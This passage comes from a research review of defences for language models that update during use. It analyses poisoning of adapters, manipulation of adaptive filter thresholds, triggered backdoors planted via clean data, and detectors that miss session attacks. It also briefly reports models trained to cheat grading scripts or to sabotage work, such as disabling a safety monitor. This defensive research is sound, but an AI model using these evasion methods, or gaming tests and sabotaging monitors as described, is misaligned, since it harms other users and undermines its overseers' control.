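The risk of deliberate corruption in the other language-model defences is inferred from how they learn. TIM's adapter learns refusals from the attacks it catches, so an attacker might write real attacks in the language nurses or chemists use, making the model refuse people in those professions more often. Teaching TIM to comply with harmful requests would probably be harder, because it never trains on harmful answers as examples to follow. Khattar and colleagues found that majority voting can also strengthen refusals, and it might do so for harmless requests. Someone might also try to influence *GuardrailAgent*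 by publishing misleading research for it to find.

Sangfor's label checks could catch harmless requests that the system has wrongly marked as harmful, which are the kind of training data over-refusal attacks produce. Human confirmation alone would help less, because the attacker's original jailbreak is harmful and a reviewer would correctly confirm it.

### A threshold that attackers can move

A filter can be vulnerable even if it updates only its threshold for a high score. For example, a hypothetical filter could give every request a risk score and flag the highest-scoring 5% of the last 1,000, or 50 requests. If 3% of ordinary traffic is harmful and the filter scores every harmful request above every harmless one, it flags all 30 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones.

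Suppose an attacker sends 100 of the last 1,000 requests, and all of them score above everyone else's. The filter flags the top 5%, so all 50 flags fall on the attacker's requests, and every harmful request from other users passes. The attacker needs only 50 such requests to use up the flags. Monitoring the filter's overall flag rate would not reveal the attack, because the rate stays at 5%.

Low-scoring requests can cause the opposite problem, in which the system flags more harmless requests. If the attacker sends 500 requests that score below everyone else's, all 50 flags fall on the 500 requests from other users.

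| Attacker's inputs | Other users' harmful requests that pass | Other users' harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 20 of 970 (2.1%) |
| 100 with the highest scores | 27 of 27 | 0 of 873 |
| 500 with the lowest scores | 0 of 15 | 35 of 485 (7.2%) |

This result comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment, but it applies to any filter that sets its threshold from recent traffic. A fixed threshold avoids the problem, but the provider has to update it by hand when normal traffic changes.

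To find new harmful subjects, Sangfor's system measures how far each conversation is from its nearest neighbours in the training data, and selects conversations beyond the 99th percentile of the distances within that data. Live traffic can't move this threshold directly, but the system recalculates it after each update so that a subject the filter has learned no longer looks new. If poisoned examples got into the training data, similar requests might also stop looking new and never reach a reviewer, though this risk too is only an inference.

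## Which safeguards carry over to language models

Most safeguards for image models have a counterpart for language models, but a chat service often can't meet the conditions they depend on. Some need a majority of honest inputs, but one user may write all the text that a session adapter learns from. Others work only if harmful inputs look unusual or make the model uncertain, and attackers can often write inputs that do neither.

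### Averaging without an honest majority

MedBN replaces a batch mean with a median, because an attacker who supplies less than half of the values can shift the median only by a limited amount. Language models don't normalise across a batch, so the nearest counterpart is to apply the same idea to weight updates. Each user's data produces a change to a shared adapter, and the service takes the median change or drops the extreme ones before combining the rest. This can't protect a session adapter, because if its only user is an attacker, the median update is malicious too.

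It might work when a service pools updates from many users. The closest tests come from federated learning, in which clients train on their own data and send only the weight changes to a server. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten clients training an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients at random and combined their updates. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier judged safe, for honest clients using two sets of conversations. A trimmed mean drops the extreme values of each weight, and Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest together.

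| Malicious clients | How the server combined updates | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain average | 75.8% | 53.9% |
| 3 of 10 | Plain average | 14.8% | 7.9% |
| 3 of 10 | Trimmed mean | 11.4% | 6.0% |
| 3 of 10 | Multi-Krum | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| 3 of 10 | Probe on the updates | 77.1% | 51.4% |

The robust averages barely helped, partly because the server combined only three updates per round. The chance that at least two of the three chosen clients were malicious is 22/120, so attackers held the majority in about 18 rounds out of 100. A service that combined updates from a hundred users at once would almost never face a malicious majority if only 30% of its users were malicious. Tao and colleagues give another reason, which combining more updates wouldn't fix. Robust averages often rely on honest updates resembling each other, and adapter updates from different people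 may not.

*FedLNS* (2026) reports a slightly better result for the median. When 40% of clients were malicious, perplexity rose by 28.0% with a plain average, 18.0% with the median and 36.1% with a trimmed mean. But the models in this test predicted text very badly even without an attack, with a perplexity of about 1,250 for the paper's own method. Perplexity is also a weak indicator of refusals.

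The probe in the table is a simple classifier that separates harmful client updates from harmless ones by how they change the adapter in the model's first layer. Tao and colleagues trained it beforehand on labelled examples of both, and the server gives less weight to clients whose updates look harmful. In the version shown, each client also trains a second adapter from a fixed starting point, so that changes in the shared model don't skew the probe's results. This doubled memory use but added only five minutes to a training run of 2 hours 35 minutes.

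These results are promising, but the probe learned from the same harmful datasets that the attackers used. It also needs every client to start from the same random values, and it may transfer poorly to other models. Tao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who shapes updates to look harmless.

*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves a limit on poisoning for one method that learns from users' preferences. To have a significant effect, an attacker must control a number of preferences per round that grows with √s, where s is the number of users. As the service grows, the attacker needs more preferences, but fewer relative to the number of users. Ignoring constants, √s is 1% of 10,000 users and 0.1% of a million.

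An honest majority also helps only if honest users give feedback on the subject the attacker targets. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user could change a model for everyone by sending prompts and rating the answers. The attack planted invented facts, false financial news and insecure coding habits. Few other people would rate an answer about an invented fact, so honest ratings probably wouldn't outweigh the attacker's. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which trains a model on users' follow-up messages, warns that its method can't by itself tell adversarial signals from benign ones.

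### Clean data that strengthens poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where poison has more effect as more honest users contribute. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained any German, and the copy never answered in German. But when they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other prompts.

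Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model distinguish whether the number task or the name predicts German. The two always appear together in the poisoned data, and the model mostly links German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, so the name becomes the better predictor.

They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that the student shows is

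L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

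The same thing happened, more weakly, with a safety problem. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating at a task, each with a prompt telling it to care only about passing the grading script. With that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the rate with that prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate with an ordinary prompt stayed at 4.5%, so a routine test would have missed the change.

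The effect appeared in ordinary fine-tuning runs, and only under certain conditions. The clean examples must lack some feature that marks the poison, and Qwen3 8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. When poison became very rare, adding more clean data weakened the effect again. A shared chat service could still meet these conditions by accident, since other people's conversations might closely resemble the attacker's but lack the marking feature. Removing names, tags and templates that identify a source might help, but Clarke and colleagues leave that for future work.

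### Screening text before the model learns from it

A confidence filter adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute its loss on the text anyway. However, TLM's filter skips only familiar text, and in Feng and colleagues' attacks on session adapters it skipped at most 2.0% of the queries for any model. A service could reverse the rule and skip surprising text, but then the model wouldn't learn the specialist vocabulary that TLM is meant to teach.

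Screening for harmful content worked much better. Feng and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, on each of the first 11 queries and ended the session at the first one it labelled unsafe. It flagged all 100 attack sessions before the final request. The first flag came at query 6.56 on average, so the adapter would already have trained on five or six attack queries. Ending the session discards those updates. A service that blocked only the flagged query would have to discard the adapter separately or restore an earlier copy.

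We can't tell from this test how often screening would interrupt honest users. Feng and colleagues collected 400 ordinary conversations to test a different safeguard, but they give no false-alarm rate for the classifier. Small error rates add up over a conversation. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless queries, independently of each other, it would end

1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 10.5%

of harmless sessions within 11 queries. Answering the query but skipping the update would be a gentler response.

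The test also didn't include an adaptive attack, because the researchers wrote the queries in advance without trying to get past the classifier. An attacker who knew about the classifier could make the queries milder, but that would probably weaken the attack, since updates on harmless text about the same subject brought no benefit on average. Disguised queries are a bigger concern, because fixed filters have missed many unfamiliar jailbreaks and it isn't known whether training on a disguised query would help the attacker as much as training on a plain one.

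Screening must be even more accurate when users can supply worked examples with answers. Antonelli and colleagues found that a single harmful example substantially weakened refusals in most of their tests, so a filter that caught four out of five harmful examples could still fail to prevent this.

Running an 8-billion-parameter classifier on every query takes a lot of computation when the chat model is no larger. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes an approach that needs much less, now in use at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which a small probe first checks the model's internal activations. Updates disrupted the classifier in one variant of TIM, so a service that adapts its model would need to make sure its updates don't disrupt the probe. It could compute the activations with the original weights, though that takes extra computation.

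Some damaging training data contains nothing harmful for a content filter to find. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) lists failed tool calls and direct responses among the possible sources of damage, and uses gradients rather than content to find damaging examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asks a language model whether training on many rows like a given one would contribute to broad misalignment. Both methods check a dataset before training, and a live service would have to make the same judgement before each update.

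### Checking what an update did to the model

A provider can also ignore the training text and examine the updated model. Antonelli and colleagues' detector uses 100 harmful requests q_i, each with a compliant reply t_i, which the provider keeps secret. For each pair, it measures how much the update lowered the perplexity of the reply:

D_i = PPL_θ(t_i | q_i) − PPL_θ′(t_i | q_i)

where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the update. The score is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls:

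d = D̄/s_D

If perplexity falls by 8 on average with a standard deviation of 10, the score is 0.8. The threshold for Qwen3 8B is 0.77, so the detector would flag this update. The researchers set a separate threshold for each model using half of their data.

On the other half, the detector caught every malicious request and raised false alarms on at most 2% of harmless ones. The test covered four models, and each request was a five-step adapter update on user-supplied examples. There were only 50 harmless requests per model, so 2% means one false alarm, and the true rate could be several times higher. The provider has to run the model on all the secret pairs before and after the update, although it could store the results for the original weights. Antonelli and colleagues expect an attacker who learned or guessed the pairs could evade the detector, and they didn't test adaptive attacks.

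The detector failed on session adapters, even though nobody had designed the attack to evade it. Feng and colleagues compared each final adapter with the original Qwen3 8B, and the detector flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, 73 of which had succeeded under greedy decoding. They then reset the threshold using half of the attack sessions and half of the 400 ordinary conversations, but the detector still flagged none of the remaining attacks. Allowing up to 10% false alarms when setting the threshold didn't help, which means that many harmless sessions must have scored at least as high as the attacks.

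The formula suggests why. Suppose an update lowers the perplexity of k replies out of 100 by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. The score is then

d = √(0.99k/(100 − k))

however large the fall is. For one reply it is 0.1, and it doesn't pass 0.77 until k reaches 38. The detector therefore responds to changes that affect many subjects, such as learning to begin any answer with agreement. Session attacks mainly affect their own subject. Feng and colleagues took both the attack goals and the secret requests from the same benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours, so each attack's own goal was probably on the list, but one request in a hundred makes little difference to the score.

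Checking every update separately and keeping the highest score didn't solve the problem. With the old threshold, this version flagged 80% of attack sessions and 81% of harmless ones, partly because each session had 11 chances to cross it. With a new threshold that allowed 5% false alarms during calibration, it flagged 6 of the 50 remaining attacks and 5 of 200 harmless sessions. A detector might do better if its requests matched the subject of the conversation, but this is untested.

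### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector that catches every attack can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are hostile, and its detector catches all 100 but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It then flags

0.02 × 999,900 ≈ 20,000

innocent sessions. Only about one flagged session in 200 is hostile. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each one, the review would take about 1,675 hours.

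Whether that is acceptable depends on what the provider does after a flag. An innocent user whose adapter is discarded loses little more than some adaptation, so a provider could do this automatically 20,000 times. Suspending accounts on the same evidence would be indefensible. A second check with a 2% false-alarm rate would reduce the number of innocent sessions flagged to about 400, but only if the two checks' errors were independent. For half of the flags to be correct, the overall false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000, and 50 harmless requests are too few to confirm a rate that low.

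### Penalties for moving too far

EATA limits drift by penalising changes to weights that matter for the model's existing predictions. For a language model, a more common choice is to penalise changes in the predictions themselves, by minimising

L(θ) + β·KL(p_θ₀‖p_θ)

where L is the loss on the new text, and the second term measures how far predictions on some reference text have moved from those of the original model. A larger β holds the model closer to where it started. This also slows useful learning, and the service has to run the updated model on extra text at every step.

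Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful data can make a model misaligned in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) reports that a KL penalty can lead the model to learn only the narrow behaviour. That would limit the damage in a shared model, but the model still learns the harmful behaviour in its training data, so the penalty may do little against session attacks, which are already narrow.

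A small drift can also matter a great deal. In the earlier toy example, two training steps raised the probability of agreeing to a harmful request from 1% to 6.7%. The KL divergence between the two distributions is only about 0.04, yet the chance that at least one of ten answers agrees to the request rises from 10% to 50%. If the reference text covers many subjects on which the model hasn't changed, the average penalty will be even smaller. Penalizing changes to refusals about the current subject would target the problem more directly, but the service would need suitable refusals ready.

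### Resets and separate adapters

Restoring a model's original weights after each request protects later requests, but not the answer given before the reset. Antonelli and colleagues attacked a system that reset its weights this way, and their attacks still usually succeeded within ten answers when users supplied harmful examples or an agreeable opening.

A service could reset a session adapter more often, for example every few messages. In Feng and colleagues' experiment with swapped conversations, using the original weights for the final request removed nearly all of the attack's benefit for an attacker who gets one answer. But it lowered ASR@10 only from 85% to 80%, because the conversation from the attacked session remained in the context. The service would also have to remove the compliant replies from earlier in the session.

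Giving each user a separate adapter stops one person's updates from changing the weights that another person uses. This needs no detector and doesn't depend on what the poisoned data looks like. Storage isn't a serious obstacle. The adapters in Tao and colleagues' tests had 3.41 million trainable parameters, or about 7 MB each at 16-bit precision, so a million of them would take about 7 terabytes.

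The main drawback of separate adapters for each user is that users can't benefit from what the model learns from others. Sharing one adapter across tasks improved accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, though it lowered accuracy on ARC. Separate adapters also don't stop people from weakening the model's refusals for themselves, and they don't protect a user from outsiders. If the model trains on documents, emails or web pages, whoever wrote them can influence that user's adapter, and the effect could last as long as the account does.

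### Testing an update before keeping it

A provider can treat each update as a new release, test it, and keep it only if it passes. Cursor tests each version of Composer this way. *Lattice* (2026) describes guardrails that update during use, check each change, and revert it if performance falls.

The tests need to measure both ability and safety. *TamperBench* (2026) provides both kinds for deliberately altered models. When accuracy on its general-knowledge test fell by at least 10%, scores on four other ability tests also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases, so one test that takes little compute can reveal much of the broad damage.

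Narrow damage is harder to find. Under greedy decoding, the adapters that Feng and colleagues attacked fulfilled 2.1% of harmful requests from other sessions, compared with 1% for the original model. By the usual statistical calculation, a provider would need about 2,000 test requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Running that many is feasible for a shared model with a new release every few hours, but not for a model that updates after every message in every conversation. If a hidden behaviour has a trigger, such as the name Michael, tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal the behaviour, however many are run.

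Small losses can also add up across releases. If each version can score half a point below the previous one and still pass, a model updated every five hours could lose ten points in about four days. Comparing each version with the original model as well as the previous one would prevent this.

Anthropic has tested whether audits can expose models trained to sabotage their work. The audits exposed overt sabotage, such as disabling a safety monitor instead of repairing it, but the study left subtle sabotage for future work. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* adds that people had to read the transcripts, because automated auditors alone missed subtle sabotage. Such manual review would be hard to do for a model that changes several times a day.

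### Alignment trained to survive fine-tuning

If a model's refusals could survive further training, the other safeguards would matter less. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 methods with roughly this aim. Some train the model to keep refusing after the worst small change to its weights or activations, much as SAR looks for weights where a small change does little harm. Others simulate a short attack during training and reward the model for resisting it. A few are meant to make the model useless if someone trains it to be harmful.

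The researchers tested six of these defences on four open models. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful requests and answers for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, was higher after training in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

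One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on the Zephyr model. But it had also made the model much less capable, with an average score on ability tests of 0.425, against 0.664 without the defence. In some other runs, harmfulness rose only as ability fell, which would leave the attacker with a less capable model.

These attackers had the weights and could train for as long as they liked, whereas a test-time attack on one request may have only a few steps. The defences might work better against such an attack, since many protect against small changes or short attacks. The experiment can't settle this, because its learning rate was still warming up during the first 337 steps. The long runs are more relevant to a model that keeps its updates for all users. At one update for every 100 inputs, as in TLM's online test, such a model would reach 3,375 steps after 337,500 inputs, though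 an attacker would control only some of those inputs.

### Safeguards by persistence

The table compares the safeguards at each level of persistence. "Untested" means that no one has measured how well the safeguard protects a language model from an attacker at that level.

| Safeguard | One request | One session | One user's account | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust averaging | No honest majority if the user is the attacker | No honest majority if the user is the attacker | No honest majority if the user is the attacker | Barely helped refusals with 30% malicious clients |
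| Probe on pooled updates | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Restored safe answers almost fully; adaptive attacks untested |
| Harmful-content screening | Untested | Flagged 100 of 100 attacks; false alarms and adaptive attacks untested | Untested | Untested |
| TLM's perplexity threshold | Untested | Skipped at most 2% of attack queries | Untested | Untested |
| Perplexity detector | Caught all attacks with at most 2% false alarms; adaptive attacks untested | Caught 0 of 100 attacks | Untested | Untested |
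| Drift penalty | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Reset | Attacks can succeed before the reset | Ends carry-over between sessions; resets within a session untested | Untested | Untested |
| Separate adapters | Users can still attack their own | Users can still attack their own | Protect other users by design; poisoning by outsiders untested | Incompatible with shared updates |
| Tests before keeping an update | Untested | Untested | Untested | In use at Cursor; poisoning untested |
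| Alignment trained to survive fine-tuning | Untested | Untested | Untested | Weakened in all 72 long fine-tuning runs; live updates untested |
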